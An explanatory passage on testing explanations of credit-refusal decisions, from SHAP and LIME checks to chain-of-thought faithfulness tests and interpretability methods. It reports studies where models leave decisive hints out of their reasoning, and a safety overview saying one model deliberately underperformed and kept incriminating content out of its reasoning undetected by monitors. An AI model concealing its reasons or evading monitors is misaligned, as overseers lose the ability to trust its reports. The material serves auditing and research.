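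The law gives some support for choosing a reference close to the cut-off. A notice explains why the lender refused instead of accepting, and Regulation B's official interpretation suggests, as one option, comparing the applicant with people who only just passed. This comparison also serves the notice's educational purpose by showing applicants where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a profile with a predicted risk of 1.6%, well below the 25% cut-off.

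The retailer's reference customer, at 0.08, is also well below the cut-off. The retailer could instead use an accepted customer who scores 0.16 and has also missed two payments, but has 30% utilisation and 36 months' history. Missed payments would then account for none of the gap, and utilisation for 0.11 of the 0.16. The comprehensiveness of the notice that names only missed payments would fall from 0.18 to 0.

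The law supports this but does not require it, because the other suggested comparison is with the average of all applicants, which may be far from the cut-off.

The law does not specify how to treat factors that matter only in combination. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Overdue accounts add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is on the record. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice listing the top two reasons would name overdue accounts and inquiries. If the high utilisation figure were a reporting error, correcting it would remove the whole 4, but the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

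Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect among factors. A cautious lender could rank the factors both ways and name any that come near the top of either list. In the example with the reporting error, the lender would name all four factors, which is still within the suggested maximum.

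### When SHAP and LIME disagree

Many developers check an explanation by computing a second one with another method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They worried when methods gave different top inputs, ranked them differently, or when one method counted an input in the applicant's favour and another counted it against. Nearly all accepted that the numbers themselves aren't comparable, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares measure different things.

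Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some people. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, data scientists either resolved such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

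More recent results on credit data show the same problem. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a combination of five models on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, but two random lists of ten would share about six, because the model had only 17 input columns. The two methods agreed only weakly on the order of the inputs, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.43, which could have arisen by chance (p = 0.18). Pratama and Tseng computed SHAP for 100 applicants and LIME for 50, so some of the difference may come from the samples.

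The disagreement usually has a cause that a developer can look for. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that many conflicts come from unstated choices about the reference, the meaning of an absent input, or which altered records count as nearby. The retailer should give both methods the same reference and scale before comparing them. If they still disagree, a joint effect is a likely reason, because LIME's linear formula cannot represent one. Averaging the two lists, as Pratama and Tseng's system does, would hide the cause.

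Explanations can also differ because the models differ. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared the SHAP rankings of models that made the same yes-or-no predictions on 24 datasets. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. Two models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, agreed much more than a tree-based model and a linear one. Models that use the inputs differently should have different explanations, so this result isn't evidence against SHAP. But it does mean the retailer can't explain its XGBoost model by computing the reasons from a simpler model that makes the same decisions.

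### Explanations that conceal bias

All these tests rely on the company wanting the explanation to be true. The US Congress wanted lenders to give reasons partly because a lender that has to explain a refusal is less likely to discriminate. A lender that does discriminate therefore has a motive to produce an innocent explanation.

As Patel recounts, Slack and colleagues showed that SHAP and LIME can both produce harmless-looking explanations of a biased model. Such a model gives unbiased outputs on the artificial records that both methods use, so agreement between them does not show that their explanations are correct.

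Besides choosing a convenient reference, a company can mislead in other, less technical ways. Patel cites work by Hwang and colleagues suggesting that a company could make a discriminatory model look neutral just by changing how it groups an input such as age.

Several precautions make this harder:

- Identify the model. Patel stored a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of his model's split points and output values, and checked it again after computing the explanations. An auditor can do the same, and can also check that the model reproduces past decisions on real applications.
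- Use realistic records, as conditional SHAP tries to do, to leave the model less room to behave differently under test.
- Test the suspected cause directly. The auditor can rerun real applications with only that characteristic changed, and compare refusal rates between groups in case the model relies on a stand-in such as postcode.
- Fix the reference, the bands and the method in advance, and have someone other than the developer run the explanation.

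These precautions also help honest companies by catching accidental errors. They don't prove that a model is fair. A company that controls the model, the records and the explanation software can still deceive an auditor who sees only the results.

### Scrambling, planting and repeating

Some checks don't require anyone to decide what a good explanation of the real model would look like.

One test is to scramble the model's parameters and compute the explanation again. In XGBoost, for example, the developer could shuffle the values at the ends of the trees. The scrambled model's scores no longer reflect credit risk, so the reasons should change. If they stay the same, they didn't come from the model. SHAP and LIME will normally pass because they work from the model's outputs, but the full process that turns a score into a letter might not. A drafting model that receives only the word "declined"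 would keep citing missed payments whatever the scoring model did.

Another test uses a model whose output has a known cause. The developer writes a model that returns 0.32 if utilisation is 75% or more and 0.08 otherwise. A correct explanation of the applicant's score must assign 0.24 to utilisation and 0 to everything else. In a harder version, the model returns 0.32 only if high utilisation and missed payments occur together, and exact Shapley values assign 0.12 to each.

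The planted cause has to be in the model itself. If the developer plants it only in the training data, the model may learn to use a correlated input instead, and an explanation that names that input would be correct. Another test, retraining the model without the top-ranked inputs, has a similar problem. Even if the original model relied heavily on missed payments, a model retrained without them could compensate by relying more on utilisation.

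Passing on a planted cause is necessary but doesn't prove much about the real model, whose true reasons nobody knows in advance.

The easiest check is to generate the explanation again. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs on the same model and case can change the top-ranked inputs, including which one ranks first, even for high-confidence predictions. A single run is therefore best treated as one sample from a range of possible explanations.

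Patel compared changes in a share with the random differences between such reruns, and counted a change as large only if it exceeded 95% of them. He also found that a common measure of LIME's quality, how well its linear formula fits the model nearby, barely changed even when the shares did. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the shares are stable.

The retailer can avoid random variation by calculating its Shapley values exactly. If the values then change from one day to the next, the model or the data must have changed, or the software has a fault.

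### What data protection experts thought

An explanation can pass every technical test and still not help the person who receives it. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether common explanations meet the requirements of the GDPR. They collected nine valid questionnaires and interviewed six legal professionals. The case was a bank's automated decision on a customer's credit application, and the explanations included SHAP values and contrastive examples, which show similar applicants who got a different result.

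The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would let the applicant exercise their rights, such as contesting the decision. They also discussed the conflict of interest between a bank, which may prefer to reveal little, and an applicant, who needs enough detail to object.

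The study had few participants, all chosen for their expertise, so it can't show what lawyers in general think. It also predates the CJEU's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, since State and colleagues designed the study when the AI Act was still a draft. But the judgment is consistent with the study, because the court also judged an explanation by whether the person can use it to contest the decision. A list of SHAP values alone is unlikely to be enough, even if it is faithful to the model.

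### A test protocol

The retailer can combine these checks into one procedure. It needs to repeat the planted-cause and scrambling tests only when the explanation software changes, and it can run most of the others on a sample of refusals for each new version of the model. Rescoring the application and checking the letter take little enough effort to do for every refusal.

The letter needs its own check because mistakes can occur after the calculation. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four most important factors for an applicant and told it whether each raised or lowered the risk. In one case they audited, the model described three factors as raising the risk when they lowered it.

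| Step | What to do | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Settle the meaning | Write down what the notice is supposed to tell the applicant, the reference, the number of reasons and the settings | Nobody can interpret the later results, and anyone can improve them by changing the settings |
| 2. Rescore | Run the stored application through the stored model and expect 0.32 | The retailer is about to explain the wrong model or the wrong data, and should stop |
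| 3. Plant a cause | Explain a test model whose reasons are known | The method or the code is wrong, so its output for real applicants is worthless |
| 4. Scramble the model | Expect different reasons | The reasons come from somewhere else, such as a template or an old saved result |
| 5. Repeat the run | Use different random choices and compare the top reasons | The method needs more samples or an exact calculation; if two reasons keep swapping places, name both |
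| 6. Keep and remove the reasons | Calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and check the outcome too | Poor sufficiency suggests a missing reason; poor comprehensiveness suggests that a named reason mattered little or that another input has the same effect |
| 7. Try a second method | Use the same reference and scale | One method may be wrong, but a joint effect is just as likely, so test combinations of inputs |
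| 8. Look for concealment | Have someone independent test real applications for the suspected bias | The problem may be in the model, and a better explanation won't fix it |
| 9. Check the letter | Compare every reason and its direction with the figures | The calculation may be right, but the applicant would receive a false reason, so correct the letter before sending it |

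## Asking a language model for its reasons

A language model can supply the reasons in a refusal letter in two ways, and the applicant can't tell which one the retailer used. It can put into words the score and input shares that another model has already produced, in which case the retailer can check the letter against stored figures. Or it can read the file, make the decision itself and then explain it. The retailer then has no such figures and has to run experiments to find out whether the explanation is true.

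### Putting another model's numbers into words

Suppose the drafting model receives the declined applicant's stored record, with the score, the cut-off, the three inputs and their Shapley values. It writes:

> We declined your application mainly because you are using 80% of your available credit. Your two missed payments and short time as a customer also counted against you. If you reduce your credit use to 30%, you will qualify.

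The letter gets the applicant's details right, and all three inputs did raise the score. But "mainly" is wrong, because missed payments had the largest share (0.127, against 0.077 for utilisation). The last sentence is also wrong, because with utilisation at 30% and everything else unchanged, the score was 0.20, which still means refusal.

The retailer can catch both mistakes automatically:

1. Break the finished letter into separate claims, recording for each one the input, its value, its direction and its rank.
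2. Use ordinary code to compare each claim with the stored record.
3. Reject any reason that has no match in the record, such as a remark about income.
4. Rerun the scoring model for every sentence about what would have changed the outcome.
5. If any check fails, send a fixed template with the correct figures filled in.

If a language model does the first step, it can also make mistakes, so a person should read a sample of the letters. The retailer should also test the drafting model with altered figures, for example by swapping the shares of missed payments and tenure in a test record. The new letter should then give tenure as the main reason. If it still leads with missed payments, it isn't based on the record. The template alone may be enough for a US notice, which only has to name the principal reasons.

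### A model that decides and explains

*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) describes LEXMA, a system trained to decide mortgage applications and explain its decisions. It uses Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. For each application it writes out some reasoning, then a short explanation for either a loan officer or the applicant, and finally "Approved" or "Denied".

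Training had three stages. The model first learned to imitate 30,000 example responses from GPT-5. It then generated several complete responses to each of 15,000 applications, and training raised the probability of those that matched the lender's real decision. The last stage used 1,000 applications to adjust the tone of the letters to applicants by rewarding short words, short sentences and polite phrases such as "thank you".

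The version for loan officers made the same decision as the lender in 84.5% of test cases, compared with 62.7% for the untrained model and 87.5% for XGBoost. GPT-5 matched the lender in 63.9% of cases, less than the roughly 75% that would have come from approving everyone. Three loan professionals preferred LEXMA's explanations to the untrained model's in 24 of 30 comparisons, and people recruited online preferred them in 418 of 536. Some of that preference may reflect LEXMA's better decisions, since the untrained model was often explaining a wrong one.

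Cheng and colleagues argue that writing the explanation before the decision links the two. That order allows the explanation to influence the decision but doesn't guarantee that it will, because the model still has the whole application as input when it produces the decision. Correct decisions, high ratings and a polite tone don't show that the stated reasons produced the decision.

The design could also lead a lender to give the loan officer and the applicant different decisions, because the officer's note and the applicant's letter come from separate runs, each with its own decision. Based on the published error rates, the officers' version approved about 74% of the test cases and the applicants' version about 87%, so the two messages would have given different decisions in at least 13% of cases. The retailer can avoid this by making the decision once and giving the result to whichever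 model writes the messages.

### How reasoning can help and still omit the cause

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. Each piece it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Once the model has written "balance €2,400, limit €3,000, utilisation 80%", it can use the 80% later without working it out again. Writing out the steps can therefore improve the answer to a long problem.

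But the text doesn't have to contain everything that affects the answer. Suppose the retailer uses a language model to review files, and one file includes an account manager's note recommending approval. The note remains in the input at every step, so it can affect the decision through calculations inside the network even if the written steps mention only payments and utilisation. (The next section covers methods for examining those calculations.) If training rewards only correct final answers, the model isn't rewarded for mentioning the note.

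Researchers often overlook the limits of chains of thought as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

### The planted-cue test

The usual way to look for omissions is to add a cue to the input and see whether the explanation mentions it. The retailer could do this with 400 past files:

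1. Run each file without a note and record the decision.
2. Add an account manager's note that recommends the opposite decision, and run the file again.
3. Keep the files in which the decision changed to the one in the note. Suppose there are 60.
4. Count how many of those 60 explanations mention the note. Suppose 21 do.

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{changed decisions whose explanation mentions the cue}}{\text{changed decisions}} = \frac{21}{60} = 35\%$$

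The other 340 files don't count, because leaving out a note that changed nothing isn't misleading. In the remaining 39 of the 60 files, the note apparently reversed the decision, but the explanation gave only other reasons. A clerk reading one of those explanations would not learn that a colleague's opinion had determined the result.

With only 60 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 48%. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so the retailer should run the files twice without the note. If 12 decisions change between those two runs, perhaps only 48 of the 60 changes are due to the note, and the rate would then be up to 21/48, or 44%.

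### What the published tests found

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought rarely mentioned them. Chen and colleagues (2025) put six kinds of hint in prompts to two models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says in its account of the study that chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that an explanation is complete.

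*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another was a statement that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation.

The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses at a time explained little of the difference. For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The retailer therefore has to test the model it intends to use, because it can't reliably predict the rate from the model's size or from another model's published rate.

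DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, far above Chen and colleagues' 39%. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the hints were more explicit, the supplier may have updated the model, and the study used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

### What counts as a mention

How often models are found to acknowledge a hint depends on the method of measurement, even when the outputs are identical. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applies three methods to the same 10,276 changed answers. A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4%. Sending the cases without a match to a panel of three language models raised the rate to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, looked for evidence that the hint was a reason for the answer, which gave a rate of 69.7%.

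The differences were much larger for some hints than for others:

| Hint | Pattern search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An unauthorised look at the answer key gave this answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |

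The account manager's note is most like the expert's opinion, which is the case where the methods disagree most. In 883 cases, the pattern search and panel counted an acknowledgement of the expert and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. The reverse happened only twice. Many chains of thought apparently mentioned the expert, a professor, and then presented the answer as if the model had worked it out itself.

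The ranking of the models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the pattern search and panel and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. Young used agreement between automated methods in place of human labels and doesn't claim that any method is correct. The retailer has to decide what to measure. If 21 of 60 explanations mention the account manager's note but only 9 give it as a reason for the decision, the rate is 35% by one definition and 15% by the other. Two people should label a sample by hand before the retailer trusts an automatic count.

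### Reasoning text and final answers

Many recent models produce a long chain of thought and then a separate, shorter answer. *Lie to Me* reports that, by a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers.

Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines both texts for each of 10,506 responses that gave the answer in the hint:

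| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The gap between the chain of thought and the final answer depended heavily on the model. In 819 cases, GPT-OSS-120B's final answers never contained the keywords, although 93% of its chains of thought did. With Qwen3.5-27B, the keywords appeared in the chain of thought but not the final answer in only 19.6% of cases.

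*Lie to Me* interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but a keyword count can't establish that. The keywords include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by accident in a text thousands of words long. The prompts also asked for one answer to an exam question, so a short reply could leave out the hint just because it was brief. Still, the result matters to a business that keeps only the final answers, because the clerk handling a complaint might have no record that the account manager's note influenced the answer.

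### Whether customers see the raw reasoning

A business can store the complete chain of thought if it runs an open-weight model itself, but may receive only part of it when using a model through a supplier. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all documented that developers using their newest reasoning models would get a summary instead of the raw text. Anthropic had returned the full text for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and switched to summaries with Claude 4. Suppliers can change this with each new model, so the retailer should check the current documentation for the model it uses.

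A summary can omit parts of the raw reasoning. If the raw reasoning mentions the account manager's note in 50 of the 60 changed cases and the summary keeps 30 of those mentions, the retailer will measure a rate of 50%, not 83%. The retailer should run the planted-cue test on the text it will receive and store. It should also label that text as a summary in its records, so that an auditor doesn't mistake it for the full reasoning.

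### Testing whether the steps matter

The planted-cue test looks for something missing from the reasoning. Researchers have also tested whether the steps that are there affect the answer.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer without mentioning the error, that step had not determined the result.

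With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on easy maths problems, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. The model silently ignored the error in 94.5% of the easy maths cases.

The kind of error also differed between these tasks, so Jia and Mu tested further combinations of error and task. Errors in wording carried through in only 6.5% of the easy maths cases, while numerical errors carried through in 64.5% of the difficult arithmetic cases. The difficulty of the task for that model mattered far more than the kind of error. A DeepSeek model trained specifically for reasoning was less likely to carry errors through.

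If this pattern holds for lending, the model's reasoning may have little effect on an obvious refusal but may influence the decision on a borderline file. The retailer can check by changing "utilisation 80%" to "utilisation 30%" halfway through the reasoning and letting the model continue. LEXMA's developers could similarly edit an explanation and see whether the decision that follows changes.

Anthropic reports that faithfulness in Chen and colleagues' study was on average lower on harder questions. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the two experiments measure different things. A model can depend on its written steps to solve a hard problem and still fail to mention a hint that also affected the answer.

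### Finding the steps that changed the answer

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues measured the effect of individual steps. They stopped the model before a step, let it finish 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same from just after the step:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the probability of reaching the original answer from the text so far, $Q(s,a)$ is the probability after adding step $a$, and $A(s,a)$ is the effect of that step. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The probability didn't change the first time, but the second time the model found a wrong sign and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%.

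The two sentences looked equally important, and other language models that judged the steps from the text alone had similar trouble. The best judge's score was about one-ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise on one set of problems, and about one-sixth on another. Specially trained judges did much better when the final answer was wrong, but still missed most of the important steps when it was right.

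Du and colleagues also applied this method to 100 stories in which most readers thought the author had behaved badly. They gave the stories to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with and without a planted cue that suggested the opposite. The model gave the answer suggested by the cue in 37% of the stories without the cue and 95% with it. Adding the cue also reduced the share of responses with at least one reasoning step that had a clear effect, from 58% to 15%. The cue had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began.

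This exposes a weakness in the acknowledgement rate. A chain of thought that mentions the account manager's note counts as an acknowledgement even if none of the arguments that follow affects the answer.

However, a step with no measured effect may still be useful. If the model would calculate the utilisation correctly every time, the sentence with that calculation won't change the probability, even though the decision needs that number. Most of these experiments used small models and maths problems, so the percentages may not apply to a large model that reviews credit files.

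### Can incomplete reasoning still be useful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the way researchers interpret planted-cue tests. It argues that a missing hint doesn't by itself show that the reasoning is unfaithful, because nobody should expect written steps to capture everything that happens inside a network. That argument is less reassuring when the omitted detail was decisive, and planted-cue tests count only cases in which the hint changed the answer.

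METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, accepts in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that readers can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value. But its experiments suggest that the text might still contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps the model with memory and planning. On this view, the text can be useful evidence even if it is a poor account of the model's reasons.

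The right standard for a model's stated reasoning depends on how the retailer will use it. An auditor looking for misuse of personal data can search the reasoning for mentions of postcodes or nationality and investigate each one. This can find real problems even if the reasoning is incomplete, but finding no mentions doesn't prove that the model ignored such data. A refusal letter needs a stricter standard, because leaving out a principal reason makes the letter wrong.

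Monitoring can also become less effective from one version to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests it deliberately performed below its ability without the monitors detecting it.

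These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The findings don't show that Astra would conceal its reasons for an ordinary credit decision, but they do mean that the retailer should repeat its planted-cue test when it changes models. If the new model hardly ever follows the account manager's note, the retailer will have too few changed decisions to calculate a useful rate and will need a different cue.

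### Asking for predictions

The retailer can also ask the model questions with checkable answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training language models so that their descriptions of their own behaviour match what they do. The retailer can use the same comparison to test an existing model. It asks whether the model would still have refused an application with utilisation at 30%, rather than why it refused, then runs the changed file in a new session to check the answer.

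Suppose the retailer does this for 100 refused files, and the change reverses 20 of the refusals. A model that always predicted "still refused" would be right 80 times, even with no ability to predict its own behaviour. If the real model correctly predicts 12 of the 20 reversals and 72 of the 80 repeated refusals, it is right 84 times, which is only slightly better, and it misses 8 of the 20 applicants for whom the change would have mattered. The retailer should therefore report accuracy for the two groups separately. For any individual letter, it should rerun the changed file, several times if the answers vary, and use the results instead of the model's prediction.

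## Looking inside a language model

The simplest way to study what a language model computes, rather than what it writes about itself, is to change a file and run the model on it again. This needs no special access, whereas most other methods need the model's weights. The most ambitious methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains a neural network's output through its internal computations.

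### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these numbers, and the updated numbers are the model's activations. Unlike the weights, the activations change from one applicant's file to the next.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes two kinds of component in a language model. Attention layers move information between positions, so a missed payment on page one of a file can affect the answer the model writes after the last page. Multi-layer perceptrons use collections of neurons to process the information at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine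 what it writes next.

### Removing or changing parts of the prompt

Suppose the retailer's language model decides applications by reading the whole file. One file has a line recording two missed payments and a note from the account manager, who mentions the missed payments and recommends refusal. The retailer runs four versions of the file 50 times each, because the answers can vary:

| Version of the file | Declined |
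|---|---|
| Complete | 46 of 50 |
| Without the payment line | 44 of 50 |
| Without the note | 21 of 50 |
| Without either | 6 of 50 |

The payment line accounts for 15 refusals in 50 when the note is absent (21 against 6), but for a difference of only two runs when the note is present (second row), which could easily be chance. The note repeats the payment history, so deleting only one of them leaves the information in the file. If the two pieces of text were treated as inputs, SHAP would attribute 31.5 of the 40 extra refusals to the note and 8.5 to the payment line.

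Testing every pair of passages soon requires a lot of computation. A file with 20 passages has 190 pairs, which would take 9,500 runs at 50 runs per pair. Deleting text can also give misleading results, because the model may decline a file for looking incomplete. Replacing "two missed payments" with "no missed payments" avoids that problem and is closer to what the applicant wants to know.

These tests show that a passage changed the decision, but not how. The model might have treated the account manager's note as evidence about the applicant or as an instruction to refuse, and the counts would look the same.

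### Gradients, and whether attention explains

With the weights, a developer can calculate how sensitive the answer is to every token at once. One common version is

$$a_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial\,(z_{\text{decline}} - z_{\text{approve}})}{\partial e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ at the start, and the two $z$ values are the model's scores for the two possible answers. The derivative, or gradient, measures how the gap between the scores changes when the token's numbers change slightly.

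This takes about as much computing as a few ordinary runs, even for a long file. But replacing "two" with "no" is a large change, so the slope at the original file may not predict its effect well. The slope can be close to zero for a token whose removal would reverse the decision.

Attention weights look more like an explanation. Atakishiyev and colleagues give the standard formula:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

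Each position has a query, a key and a value, which are the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ is the length of a query. The model compares a position's query with the keys, and the softmax function converts the results into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. A weight of 0.6 on "missed" when the model answers may not justify telling the applicant that missed payments were the main reason.

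Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace objected to treating attention weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). In the text classifiers they tested, attention weights often agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words. Jain and Wallace could also substitute very different weights and get almost the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each case, although a model learns its attention together with its other parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to use unusual attention weights and found that these weights were less useful than the original ones as a guide for a simpler model. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one worthless.

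Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention weights carry some information about the model, but not that the largest weight identifies the main reason. Both papers tested small networks with a single attention layer. By the middle layers of a large language model, each position has already gathered information from earlier ones. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found candidates for the second line's last word stored at the line break before that line. A high weight on a line break would therefore show where the model got information, but not what the information was. For these reasons, the retailer shouldn't put attention weights in a letter.

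### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on a model's activations. To test whether the activations reveal applicants' nationality, the retailer could take files from people whose nationality it knows, record the activations $h$ at one layer for each file, and fit a logistic regression that predicts nationality from $h$. If the probe predicts nationality well on new files that never state it, the activations contain that information.

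Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a probe can recover information that the model encodes but doesn't use, so a decision may not depend on what the probe finds. To test whether it does, the developer can shift the activations in the direction that raises the probe's prediction and see whether the decisions change. A probe also measures only the one concept that someone chose beforehand, so a retailer that tests for nationality will learn nothing about age.

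### Sparse autoencoders

Finding concepts that nobody chose beforehand is harder, because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. One neuron might respond to late payments, French verbs and recipes. Researchers think this happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of features:

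$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$ in the activations and a strength $f_i$ at this position. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. If a feature is active mostly in passages about overdue bills, they might call it "late payment".

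An SAE can rebuild activations accurately even if its features are wrong. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. So a retailer can't conclude from accurate rebuilding that "late payment" is a real unit of the model's computation.

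Practical tests have also been disappointing. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used SAEs to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which need much less compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on several tasks that would interest a business, including finding accidental patterns in data and spotting poor-quality datasets. SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods gave similar results. Two researchers worked on both this paper and the DeepMind study, so the studies aren't fully independent. Korznikov and colleagues are a separate group.

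*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also lists earlier studies with favourable results, in which SAEs helped to remove bias from a classifier and, when labelled data were scarce, prevented a type of output better than other methods did. It adds that each study examined a single example and that the comparisons varied in rigour.

Another defence is that probes and tools like SAEs do different jobs. Lindsey and colleagues argue that a probe may be enough to test a hypothesis once researchers have one, but that thinking of the right hypothesis is often the hardest part. The retailer should therefore use a probe if it already suspects that nationality matters, but if it has no idea why similar applicants get different answers, an SAE might help it find a hypothesis to test.

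### One attribution graph, step by step

An attribution graph traces how features influence one another between the prompt and the answer. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, describes a replacement model in which more readable components substitute for the multi-layer perceptrons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement with 30 million features. They added error terms for what the features failed to reproduce and kept the original model's attention weights fixed.

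One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. After removing minor connections and grouping related features by hand, they found these paths:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital".
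3. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both activate a "say Austin" group, which raises the score for "Austin".
4. A shortcut also runs directly from Dallas to Austin, alongside the longer path.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, having fixed their labels and groups beforehand:

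| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress Dallas | Texas and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and Texas barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace Texas with California | The model answers "Sacramento" |

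The last test is the most persuasive, because the prompt still mentions Dallas and only the intermediate step has changed. Some of the agreement between predicted and observed effects inside the network is weaker evidence, because the technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some of the predicted effects will appear. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

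The researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model computes. The method takes attention weights as given, so a graph can't show why the model used information from one part of the input rather than another. For a long credit file, that could be the main thing the retailer needs to know.

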